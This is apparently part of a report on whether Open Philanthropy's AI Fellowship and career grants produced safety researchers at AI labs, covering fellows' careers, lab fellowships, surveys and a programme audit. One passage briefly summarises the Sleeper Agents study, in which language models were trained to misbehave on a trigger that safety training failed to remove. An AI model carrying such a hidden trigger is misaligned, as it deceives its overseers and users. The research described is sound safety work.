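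Leike now co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. Formal qualifications seem to count for less there. Full-time jobs at Anthropic require a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. Its four-month fellowship for people who want to move into safety research doesn't require a PhD, published papers or a background in machine learning. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials".

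A PhD still helps, because it is one of the usual ways to acquire and prove that ability. Anthropic says a strong applicant may have done machine learning research and worked with large language models, and most doctoral students in the field have now done both.

### How Anthropic tests applicants

Anthropic described the selection process for its 2025 fellowship. Applicants listed references who had worked with them. They took a 90-minute Python programming test while Anthropic collected written feedback from the references, then had a 55-minute coding interview that didn't involve machine learning. In the final round, they discussed research ideas with a team lead for 15 minutes and completed a take-home research project, with five hours for the work and 30 minutes for a review, while Anthropic called their references.

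The tests took about eight hours in total. Programming came first, so an applicant with excellent ideas who programmed badly could fail before anyone asked about the ideas. This is a hurdle for people with mainly theoretical training, even if a fellowship pays for their PhD.

Anthropic also consulted referees twice, in writing and by phone, which suggests that it puts a lot of weight on the opinions of people who have worked with the applicant. Samuel Bowman, the New York University professor who joined Anthropic, has a section called "Anthropic Referrals and Career Advice" on his university page, NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, presumably because enough people ask him for referrals to make the section worthwhile. A student with a well-connected adviser has an advantage here, regardless of who funds the student.

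### Six AI Fellows who joined labs

At least six AI Fellows from the last three classes went on to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, most of them to work on safety. This section covers them because they got these jobs, so their histories can't be used to estimate how often fellows were hired by these labs.

| Fellow | Class | Advisers | Other funding for the PhD | PhD | First lab job afterwards |
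|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela | National Science Foundation | Finished | Anthropic, 2022 |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Noah Goodman | None known | Finished | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Klein | None known | Probably left early | OpenAI, by 2024 |
| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Noah Goodman | National Science Foundation | Finished in 2023 | Anthropic |
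| Erik Jenner | 2022 | Stuart Russell | Future of Life Institute | Unclear | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Stuart Russell | Future of Life Institute | Unclear | Anthropic, 2024 |

Jenner and Treutlein were about to start their PhDs when they won their fellowships, and both were at a lab within three years. Burns also went to OpenAI within three years of starting a PhD. The three probably left their programs when a lab made an offer, though they may have finished unusually fast. In either case, Open Philanthropy probably paid for only about half of the five years it had been ready to support.

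The difference in pay makes early departures easy to understand. One commenter on a forum post about joining Anthropic estimated that it offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, nearly 14 times an AI Fellow's stipend. Even if the actual figure were half that, it would be hard for a student to ignore.

#### Ethan Perez

Perez became interested in AI safety as an undergraduate after finding 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. He then read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he discussed the long-term effects of AI with its advisers and was particularly inspired by "debate", a proposed safety technique in which two AI systems argue and a human judges who won. He interned at Mila in Montreal. Later he considered postponing his PhD to start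 a robotics company with a friend, but decided against it after a last-minute call with an adviser.

80,000 Hours has an obvious interest in telling this story, but other evidence fits it. Open Philanthropy says that when Perez won the AI Fellowship, he was already trying to build systems that could answer questions people cannot. In *Ethan Perez*, a statement the Future of Life Institute published while he was at New York University, he said he wanted to train AI on objectives closer to what people care about.

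He also had a strong record in mainstream research, having helped develop retrieval-augmented generation, a widely used method in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. His safety papers covered debate, ways of finding failures in language models, and training on human feedback. When he joined Anthropic in 2022, about a year after it was founded, probably few people had experience in both mainstream and safety research. He later led its adversarial robustness team.

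The award probably made little difference to whether he did a PhD, because the National Science Foundation also funded him, according to his profile on Manifund, a charitable funding site. It may have given him more freedom during the degree. The decisions that seem to have mattered most, to take AI risk seriously and to stay in research, came before the award. 80,000 Hours may deserve some credit for those decisions, more than anyone else outside his universities.

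#### Collin Burns

Burns also had an impressive record before the award. In 2021, the year he started his PhD at Berkeley, he published two papers with Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt (Burns). The papers introduced MMLU and MATH, which became two of the best-known tests of language models. Hendrycks was an AI Fellow from the previous year, and Steinhardt became Burns's adviser. So Burns had already found the research group he would join, and according to his Open Philanthropy award biography, he already wanted to make AI more trustworthy and "aligned with human values".

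*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* made Burns known in alignment research. He and his co-authors looked in a model's internal activity for signs of whether it treats a statement as true. Without using human labels, they searched for a pattern consistent with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*, an interview from his second year, he argued that human feedback would stop working once AI systems did things that people could not evaluate, so researchers should look for methods that do not need it. The paper's method later proved less promising than it first looked, but it attracted a lot of attention.

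Burns's next major paper, at OpenAI, took another approach to the same problem. He and his colleagues used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was a co-author. Leike later moved to Anthropic, and Burns joined the company in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. As his former manager, Leike may have recommended Burns, but neither man seems to have described how Burns got the job.

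The award may have helped Burns by letting him spend time on a risky idea instead of on a project his adviser already had money for. But Steinhardt's group had its own Open Philanthropy money. Steinhardt also had contacts that could help, because he had previously worked for both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. Burns could have had most of these advantages without the award, as an ordinary member of the group.

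He had left Anthropic by April 2026, when the US Commerce Department chose him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then picked someone else while he was still starting the job (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post attributed the change to the White House learning that he had worked for Anthropic.

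#### Jesse Mu and Alex Tamkin

Mu is the most plausible example of the fellowship drawing someone towards AI risk. In his award biography, he described wanting to use language to make models easier to interpret and better at handling new situations, but did not mention alignment or the long term. His public research from before 2021 looks much the same. It includes a 2020 paper explaining what individual neurons in a network respond to, and work on metaphor and on how people refer to things.

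Mu finished his PhD at Stanford in 2023, after spending time at MIT, Facebook's AI lab and DeepMind, and went to Anthropic. He is the third author of *Sleeper Agents*, which Perez also co-wrote. For the paper, researchers trained language models to behave badly when given a particular trigger, then found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Mu could have met people who worried about AI risk at the fellowship's gatherings. He may also have had such concerns already, since a one-paragraph biography is a poor guide to someone's private concerns, or developed them as AI risk became a much more common topic among language model researchers between 2021 and 2023. He thanks Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation for supporting his PhD, but this does not show whether the funding influenced him. Open Philanthropy's award can have covered only about the last two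 years of the PhD. National Science Foundation graduate fellowships normally pay for three years, so one may have covered the earlier part.

Tamkin had the same adviser at Stanford and wrote a paper with Mu in 2022 on getting models to learn the task people intended. He had worked at Google before his award. He too finished the degree and went to Anthropic, according to FAR.AI's *Alex Tamkin*, and he also worked on making neural networks easier to interpret.

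Tamkin's later projects are harder to classify as safety research. On his home page, he lists Clio (a privacy-preserving system for studying how people use AI), the Anthropic Economic Index (which tracks AI's economic effects) and Artifacts (an interface that many customers use). Clio is arguably research on harms, but Artifacts is a product. Anthropic has named him as a potential mentor for safety research, so he probably counts as part of its safety effort, though he might not under a strict definition.

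#### Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein

Jenner and Treutlein had both chosen safety before they received fellowships. Jenner had studied reward learning at CHAI before his PhD, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner*. Treutlein was investigating how AI systems might learn objectives that fail in new situations, according to the institute's *Johannes Treutlein*. Because the institute had selected both of them, Open Philanthropy's half of the award probably did not determine whether they went to Berkeley.

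Jenner published a steady run of research during his PhD, some of it on forums that lab researchers read. His posts there (Jenner) include a guide to detecting when a model's internal workings become abnormal and, in June 2024, evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead at future moves. He joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

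He would have found two people from CHAI there, Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah. A recommendation from Russell would have meant a lot to both.

Shah's path is better evidence for the university grants than any of these six careers is for the AI Fellowship. He began his PhD in 2014 on another subject and joined CHAI in his fourth year, already convinced that safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. Without a centre at Berkeley, he would have had to find another supervisor willing to take a student halfway through a degree.

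Treutlein gives the clearest account of what helped him, which was the MATS mentoring programme rather than the fellowship. He took part in summer 2022, between winning the award and starting his PhD. The 31 participants spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they wrote a paper together on the risks of models that predict the world. In MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, he says the programme acted as a "matchmaker" between them and that joining Hubinger's projects would otherwise have been harder. Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where Treutlein has worked since 2024 on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways safety methods might fail.

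A MATS testimonial will naturally favour MATS, but this one describes a specific introduction, and the later jobs are consistent with it. Open Philanthropy can claim a little of the credit because it had given MATS an early grant. Counting Treutlein only as an AI Fellow would credit the wrong programme.

### Grant staff who moved to Anthropic

Catherine Olsson helped choose the 2020 class of AI Fellows, which included Perez and Tamkin. She left Open Philanthropy in 2021 and was doing interpretability research at Anthropic by the following year. So when Perez and Tamkin arrived at Anthropic, at least one colleague had already read their fellowship applications and thought highly of them. She could have recommended either of them, which would be an effect of the award separate from the money. Nobody involved appears to have said that she did, and Perez, at least, was well enough known not to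 need a recommendation.

Two other moves came too late to explain these careers. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and former chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2025, when most of the six were already in their jobs. He is on its technical staff and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling more dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He knew Anthropic's researchers before he joined, and co-wrote *Sleeper Agents* with Perez, Mu and many others.

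Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Carlsmith, whose job at the funder did not include choosing PhD students, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he spent his years there researching how advanced AI might develop.

These moves mean that approval from Open Philanthropy and approval from Anthropic are not fully independent signs of someone's ability. Some people have worked at both, and they probably look for similar things in a researcher.

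### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic now does much of the early selection and training itself. Anthropic says its fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI started a similar scheme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in September 2026.

| | AI Fellowship (2021 terms) | Anthropic fellowship (2026) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026–27) |
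|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to five years | Four months | Nearly five months |
| Stipend | $40,000 a year | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Research money | $10,000 a year | About $15,000 a month for computing | About $15,000 a month for computing |
| Choice of topic | The student's own | From ideas that mentors propose | Within OpenAI's priority areas |
| Expected result | None fixed | Usually a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

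The labs' stipend would come to about $200,000 over a full year, five times an AI Fellow's annual stipend. Anthropic's scheme still costs less per person because it lasts only four months. The stipend and computing come to roughly $127,000, not counting the mentors' time, compared with about $215,000 for the average AI Fellow.

The fellowship also works as a long job trial, because a team learns far more about someone from four months of shared work than from eight hours of tests. Anthropic does not promise anyone a job, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show they would fit in, and it looks for people interested in a full-time role.

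According to Anthropic, more than 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time, or about five to seven people if the cohort was the planned size. Its current figure for all past cohorts is over 35% (Anthropic), so the rate seems to have stayed fairly steady as the programme grew. In a job posting from earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40% of past fellows had received an offer, which differs from the share who joined because some people turn offers down.

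If 35% of all 200 fellows had joined Anthropic, that would be about 70 people in under two years, more than all five classes of the AI Fellowship combined. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 200 may not have finished yet. Some would also have got jobs there by applying in the usual way. Even so, the company is now filling safety posts through this programme faster than any scheme built around PhDs could.

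Former AI Fellows have helped to mentor other researchers. Perez, Tamkin and Burns were among the 15 potential mentors that Anthropic named in 2025 and among the 15 it named in 2026. Jenner, at DeepMind, has worked with more than a dozen people through MATS, CHAI internships and other programmes. If Open Philanthropy's money helped any of these four get their jobs, some of its effect will be on the careers of people who never applied for its funding.

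Researchers can now work at a lab before starting a PhD. Nathan Hu, a first-year doctoral student at Stanford, spent part of a gap year as a research resident at Anthropic, working with Hubinger, and then went through MATS, according to his home page (Hu). In 2018, Leike was advising people to get the PhD first.

OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot whose first fellows will finish in February 2027, so it is too early to judge. Fellows have mentors at the company but no access to its internal systems, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. OpenAI announced the fellowship within hours of a New Yorker report that the company had dissolved several safety teams since 2024, including the Superalignment team. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows in such programmes typically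 have no direct authority over what a company releases. Google DeepMind also takes students onto research teams for several months, though it does not always label the work as safety.

### What is left for outside funders?

Outside funding matters most for people whom the labs' own schemes exclude. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada and must live there during the programme. It does sponsor visas for many full-time staff, so a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo could qualify for a job but not for the fellowship that leads to it. A PhD place usually comes with a student visa. Jenner and Treutlein both started their studies in Germany and reached American labs through Berkeley. Coefficient Giving's career development grants are open to people in any country.

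Applicants also need to be ready before they apply. Anthropic asks for fluent Python and four months of full-time work, though it may not ask for experience in machine learning. Someone with a family and a job in another field might first need six months of study, which the labs do not pay for.

Anthropic's fellows pick from projects that its staff propose, which is sensible for a four-month programme but tends to produce more of what the company already does. Burns complained in his interview that alignment had too few research agendas, and said he wanted more people to think about the problem from scratch. He was then a PhD student working on an idea of his own that might easily have failed. Anthropic later took up a related idea. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a way to draw out a model's abilities without human labels. Its co-authors include Burns,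 Perez and Leike, as well as He He of New York University, whose alignment research Open Philanthropy had also funded.

A company can also change what its fellowship is for. By September 2026 Anthropic's programme had five tracks, including one on reinforcement learning and one on the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Both subjects are useful for safety research, but at least as useful for building stronger models.

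The labs are also unlikely to replace the teachers they hire from universities. On the same university page where he discusses referrals to Anthropic, Bowman told prospective students that he was not recruiting for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and suggested they try his colleagues.

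## What people in the field say influenced their careers

Ethan Perez and Johannes Treutlein both won AI Fellowships, but 80,000 Hours and MATS seem to have influenced their careers more. Similarly, when Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 and let them name any influence, far more named student groups or careers advice than Open Philanthropy itself.

### The 2020 survey

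Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020 with Claire Zabel, who led its grants for building the effective altruism community. To make better grants, they wanted to know which efforts had helped people start working on advanced AI, biosecurity and similar concerns.

People could take part in the survey only by invitation. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to recommend people with especially promising careers, preferably people they had become aware of since mid-2017. As a guide, advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep a person they recommended from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, or about 90%, which is very high for a questionnaire that took around three hours, even with a $200 payment. But the high response rate does not make up for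 the narrow selection of people, and some advisers worked at organisations that the survey covered.

Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were studying for one, and that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

Rose and Zabel began with an open question, asking respondents what had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. Respondents listed everything they could think of, then picked the four things that had mattered most.

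People gave 867 answers when asked what had influenced their careers, and they could name anything, including medical school or their mother. About 38% of the answers named a specific person or one of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had listed in advance. Within that 38%, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit (about 15% of all answers), specific people 30% (12%), written works 15% (6%), and groups and discussion forums 10% (4%).

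Respondents also rated each of the 34 listed influences. An influence gained one point if it had "slightly helped" someone, three if it had "helped" and ten if it had "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for hindering them. Each person could answer "helped a lot" only three times. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, but none received more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered over 100 times more than the rest.

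They also measured how often people put each influence among their top three from the list and how many people mentioned it anywhere in their open answers.

Open Philanthropy came first or second on the two measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the two that used open answers. Rose suggested mostly ignoring the high rankings, because respondents may have been crediting Open Philanthropy for funding other items on the list. Respondents also knew that its staff would see their names next to their answers. The lower rankings are probably a better guide to its direct influence, but they can understate the effect of its funding, since a student who names a helpful group or mentor may not know who paid for it.

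Open Philanthropy's advisers privately gave each respondent a weight, based on their best guess at how much good the person's career would do. OpenAI scored much better with these weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. These respondents were crediting the job itself, so their answers don't show how they got it.

The survey also came too early to provide much evidence about the AI Fellowship. Rose thought most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018, and Open Philanthropy chose its first fellows in 2018.

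### The 2023 survey

The second survey covered 329 people, including AI lab employees, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal (2026) published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents again named their top four influences without a list to choose from, so one person can appear in several rows of the table.

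| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and reasoning | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Five people named each of the least-cited influences on Bergal's full list. The AI Fellowship, the career development grants, CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund do not appear on it separately. Some of the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have meant a fellowship or a grant, and others a job there or a conversation with its staff.

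The AI Fellowship had only about 40 recipients, so it could not have reached 25% in a survey of 329 people even if it had transformed every recipient's career. The survey therefore doesn't show that personal funding did little for those who received it. Judging that would require the share of recipients who named their award, and Open Philanthropy has not published how many of the 329 had received one.

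Bergal found that 60% of respondents, about 197 people, named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. That is 14 times as many as named Open Philanthropy itself. The 60% includes anyone who named 80,000 Hours, for example, which received about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy in one grant alone. The figure therefore reflects the reach of organisations that Open Philanthropy helped fund, and doesn't count its grants to individuals. Some of these organisations would have existed without its money, though probably on a smaller scale.

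Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves, and that respondents may have had those organisations in mind because they knew who was asking. A survey that recruits people through a careers programme will find many who say the programme helped them. She also notes that the answers mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022 and are not up-to-date evidence of what works. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the results.

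80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in this kind of work, gives the figure as "over 60%" without any of the warnings, although Bergal commented on a draft. 80,000 Hours came second in the survey, so it has an obvious interest in the finding.

University groups also did well in 2020, which makes their strong result more convincing. That year, local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the weighted measures that used open answers. But the benefit was very concentrated. Rose reported that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to all groups, while those at Princeton and MIT received much less, partly because some groups were newer.

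This seems to conflict with the idea that student groups matter most where no professor works on safety, since Stanford and Cambridge both had professors working on it by 2021. But people from less famous universities may have been less likely to be invited to take the survey, in which case it would have missed much of what their groups did.

### Where the capacity-building money goes

Coefficient Giving now spends heavily on the kinds of organisations that did well in the surveys. Bergal writes that the capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, over 17 times the cost of all five AI Fellowship classes. Its largest recipients include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences. It also funds many university groups. The team's 11 staff are a third of the people at Coefficient Giving who make AI grants.

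The sum is also large compared with the rest of the AI budget. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. If the $351 million includes nearly all the capacity-building money, that money made up over 40% of the total.

Bergal's career helps explain the shift away from PhD awards. She gave up her work on technical safety grants, including the AI Fellowship, partly because she thought the capacity-building team was several times, perhaps ten times, more impactful. She now thinks technical safety opportunities are significantly better than they were in 2021.

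She also argues that many people now joining larger safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by starting or joining a capacity-building organisation. Her view implies that a job on a lab safety team is often not the best result the funding could produce.

### Three career stories

Bergal could not publish individual survey answers, so she asked nine people she knew of to describe how they came to work on AI risk. She acknowledges cherry-picking them to some extent. Only two of the nine, Gabriel Wu at OpenAI and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, work at a frontier lab. Two others work at Coefficient Giving.

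Wu's career is the clearest example of a student group leading to a job on a lab safety team. When he arrived at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. Harvard had no formal AI safety group, but he joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He attended a long workshop in California and then an interpretability training camp, and later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. He worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and applied to several labs before a number of people persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment.

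He gives much of the credit to older students who singled him out and pressed him to apply for things. This is believable, because a first-year student often doesn't know which programmes exist or whether he is good enough for them. But the group that first drew him in was a few people having dinner. They might well have met without funding, whereas the workshops and training that followed cost money.

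Nanda read about AI risk online from the age of 14, went to a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers and made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to explore safety work before he was certain about it, and put him in touch with people doing it, some of whom he already knew. After graduating in 2020, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street but chose a year of internships instead.

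One of those internships was at CHAI, the university centre that had received the most money from Open Philanthropy. He describes it as "a bit of a mess" because he worked remotely from eight time zones away. He found his internship at DeepMind much more useful, because it made safety research feel like a real career with skills he could learn. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he later moved to Google DeepMind. So at least one lab was helping to persuade people to go into safety research several years before Anthropic started its fellowship.

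Marius Hobbhahn says the most about personal grants. He received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid him to do some research alongside his PhD. He says the money removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible, and that it was encouraging to know someone believed in him enough to fund him. He then paused his PhD, joined MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He had already been preparing for this career for years, so the grant probably affected when he started more than whether he did. He is much more definite about the influence of MATS, and says Apollo would not exist without it.

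Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, gives a similar account of a career development grant he received from the organisation. He told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that the grant and a separate fellowship made him useful much faster. On the funder's programme page, Bryce Cai said much the same about his own grant.

### Can people tell what changed their careers?

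Rose described the 2020 results as mainly "data about success stories". The survey contains little information about people who considered this work and chose something else, or people the community put off. If a student group inspires five members and drives away ten others who would have been just as good, only the five are likely to be invited to take a survey like this.

Faulty memory can also distort these accounts. Respondents in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been best. Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present views than they were. The same error could lead someone to overstate how much a book they read at 17 influenced a career they began at 25.

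Some people also gave inconsistent answers within a single sitting. Rose examined 50 of the 2020 responses and found that about 20% of the respondents named one organisation, work or group among their top four influences, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, examined whether people can judge a programme's effect on them. It compared what participants in an American job-training scheme thought of it with estimates of its effect from an experiment, and found the two were unrelated. Participants rated the scheme more highly if they had received more help from it or were doing well afterwards, whether or not the scheme was the reason.

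Nearly everyone Bergal and Rose surveyed was doing well by the funder's standards. If they judge as the job seekers in the public training scheme did, they would tend to credit the programmes they had been through even if those had changed nothing. That risk remains even though the job seekers were very different from Harvard students choosing between OpenAI and a PhD, and the people surveyed could point to particular events, such as a call or a workshop.

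In their 2020 questionnaire, Rose and Zabel asked whether some other event would otherwise have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures uses the answers.

Without such answers, any estimate depends on a guess. In its guide, 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each of nearly 1,000 former students around 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits the courses with nearly 100 careers. Applying the same 10% to the roughly 197 people in Bergal's 60% would give about 20 extra careers, and assuming 50% would give about 100.

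## Whether the funding changed who was hired

Suppose a lab safety team fills its one opening with a former AI Fellow. To tell if Open Philanthropy's money added a researcher to the field, one has to know whether the fellow would have reached the lab without the money and, if not, whether the lab would have hired someone equally good.

If the fellow would have joined the lab anyway, the funding didn't change who works on safety. If the fellow would otherwise have become a statistics professor, but the lab had an equally good runner-up, the funding changed who got the job without making the team stronger. The lab gained a researcher only if the fellow would not have joined without the funding and there was no equally good runner-up.

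A fellow who reached a lab counts as an addition only if the award was decisive and the lab could not have replaced them. Requiring both makes the test demanding. If the award was decisive for half of the fellows who reached the labs, and the labs could not have replaced half of those, only one in four of the fellows who reached the labs counts as an addition.

A fellowship can add to safety research even if the fellow would eventually have joined a lab without it, or if the lab would otherwise have hired someone else. A fellow who arrives two years earlier adds two years of work, and one who is slightly better than the runner-up adds the difference between them. The effect on the field also depends on where the runner-up goes. If they take a post at a safety non-profit that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a researcher, though not at the lab. If they take an unrelated job,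 the number of safety researchers doesn't change.

### Would the lab have found someone else?

Whether an extra good applicant increases the number of safety researchers at a lab depends on how the lab hires. If a team has a budget for ten people and more than ten good applicants, it will hire ten, and an extra applicant can only displace another. But a team that hires everyone who meets a very high standard, and finds few who do, will grow by one for each extra person who meets it.

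People in the field disagree about which description is closer. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four labs, so there are several new graduates for every existing post at those labs. Supporters of the programmes reply that the main safety organisations still compete fiercely for the few people who can do the work without much supervision. Both sides may be right, because teams may want to hire very few of the many applicants.

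The funding's effect on who was hired has probably changed over time as well. When Ethan Perez joined Anthropic in 2022, few people had his mix of experience, and the company might have had trouble finding someone similar. A lab hiring a new PhD in 2026 can choose from hundreds of people who have spent several months on a supervised safety project. Money spent in 2018–2020, if it reached someone who needed it, may therefore have been more likely to add a safety researcher than the same amount would be now.

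### Most AI PhDs join companies anyway

As a baseline for the first question, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada with a known type of employer went into industry in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics.

| Year | New AI PhDs with known sector | Industry | Academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
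| 2021 | 281 | 195 | 84 | 69% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The remaining few went into government. Stanford HAI's figures show that the number of people going into industry has stayed flat since 2022 while industry's share has fallen by 12 percentage points, although its summary describes the share as flat. Almost all the growth was in academia.

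The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose yearly survey is also the source of the AI figures, has newer figures for computing as a whole. Of the 2025 US graduates whose jobs are known, 61.7% went into industry. Among the departments that replied every year, the share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Departments did not know what more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates (578 of 2,093) were doing, so all these percentages could be off by a fair amount.

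The fellows were not average students, though, as most of them studied at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT. None of the three universities appears to publish figures on where its AI PhDs go. The closest evidence is an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 254 people with AI PhDs from top-ranked American universities. When they finished, 60% had planned on a career in the US private sector and 80% on one in US academia. People could give both answers, so the survey shows which careers they were open to, not which they took, but nothing in it suggests that students at the best departments avoided companies.

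A fellow who took a job at a company therefore did what most of their classmates did. Only four of the 12 early fellows followed earlier took a first job at a company, compared with about eight expected at the usual rate. Open Philanthropy may have picked students who already wanted to be professors, or the award may have made an academic career easier. Twelve people, nearly all from the first two classes of fellows, are too few to say much about the programme as a whole.

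The industry share also includes banks, chip designers and start-ups, and lab safety teams are a tiny part of it. Without the award, a student who would still have joined a company might have worked on advertising at Google. Judging the award's effect requires knowing how often students with the same interests and grades but no award end up on safety teams, and no published figure comes close to showing that. The people Open Philanthropy almost chose are the best available comparison group.

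### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

Hardly anyone in AI safety has made this sort of comparison. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 programmes that train or place people in it, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's own fellowship. None had published results for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, similar people who never applied, or applicants turned away at random. When programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on what participants told them.

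| Practice | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published any comparison group | 0 |
| Chose their measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per successful outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind their results | 2 |
| Published warnings beside their main figure | 2 |

The auditor used AI to find the claims and checked each figure against the programme's website. The audit did not cover the AI Fellowship or the career development grants, so it does not show how well Open Philanthropy evaluated either. But Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a comparison for them.

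BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or give the number of graduates. MATS published more than most. It reported that 46% of its alumni had answered its survey, and that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor considered the 30% figure the most important in the survey, because people willing to work unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That inference is reasonable for the stipend but less convincing for the programme as a whole, since someone willing to work unpaid may still have had no other way to meet a mentor.

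Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the programme's main purpose is to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible. He wrote that it deliberately picks the strongest people, who would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option. He pointed to the alumni survey, in which 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Separately, 10% of alumni reported that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

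Getting people into safety jobs sooner is a fair goal, and it can be valuable if the important work has to be done soon. Evaluators can test for this as they would for any other effect, by comparing how long participants and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first safety job. The auditor observed that this would be easier than testing for other effects, because job start dates are usually public.

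Kidd also disclosed that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed internal evaluations of MATS but had never published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grants. He first wrote that an independent analysis would not necessarily be better, because few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge safety work. When others objected, he agreed that an independent study by a capable team would be preferable, but doubted that such a team would be easy to hire.

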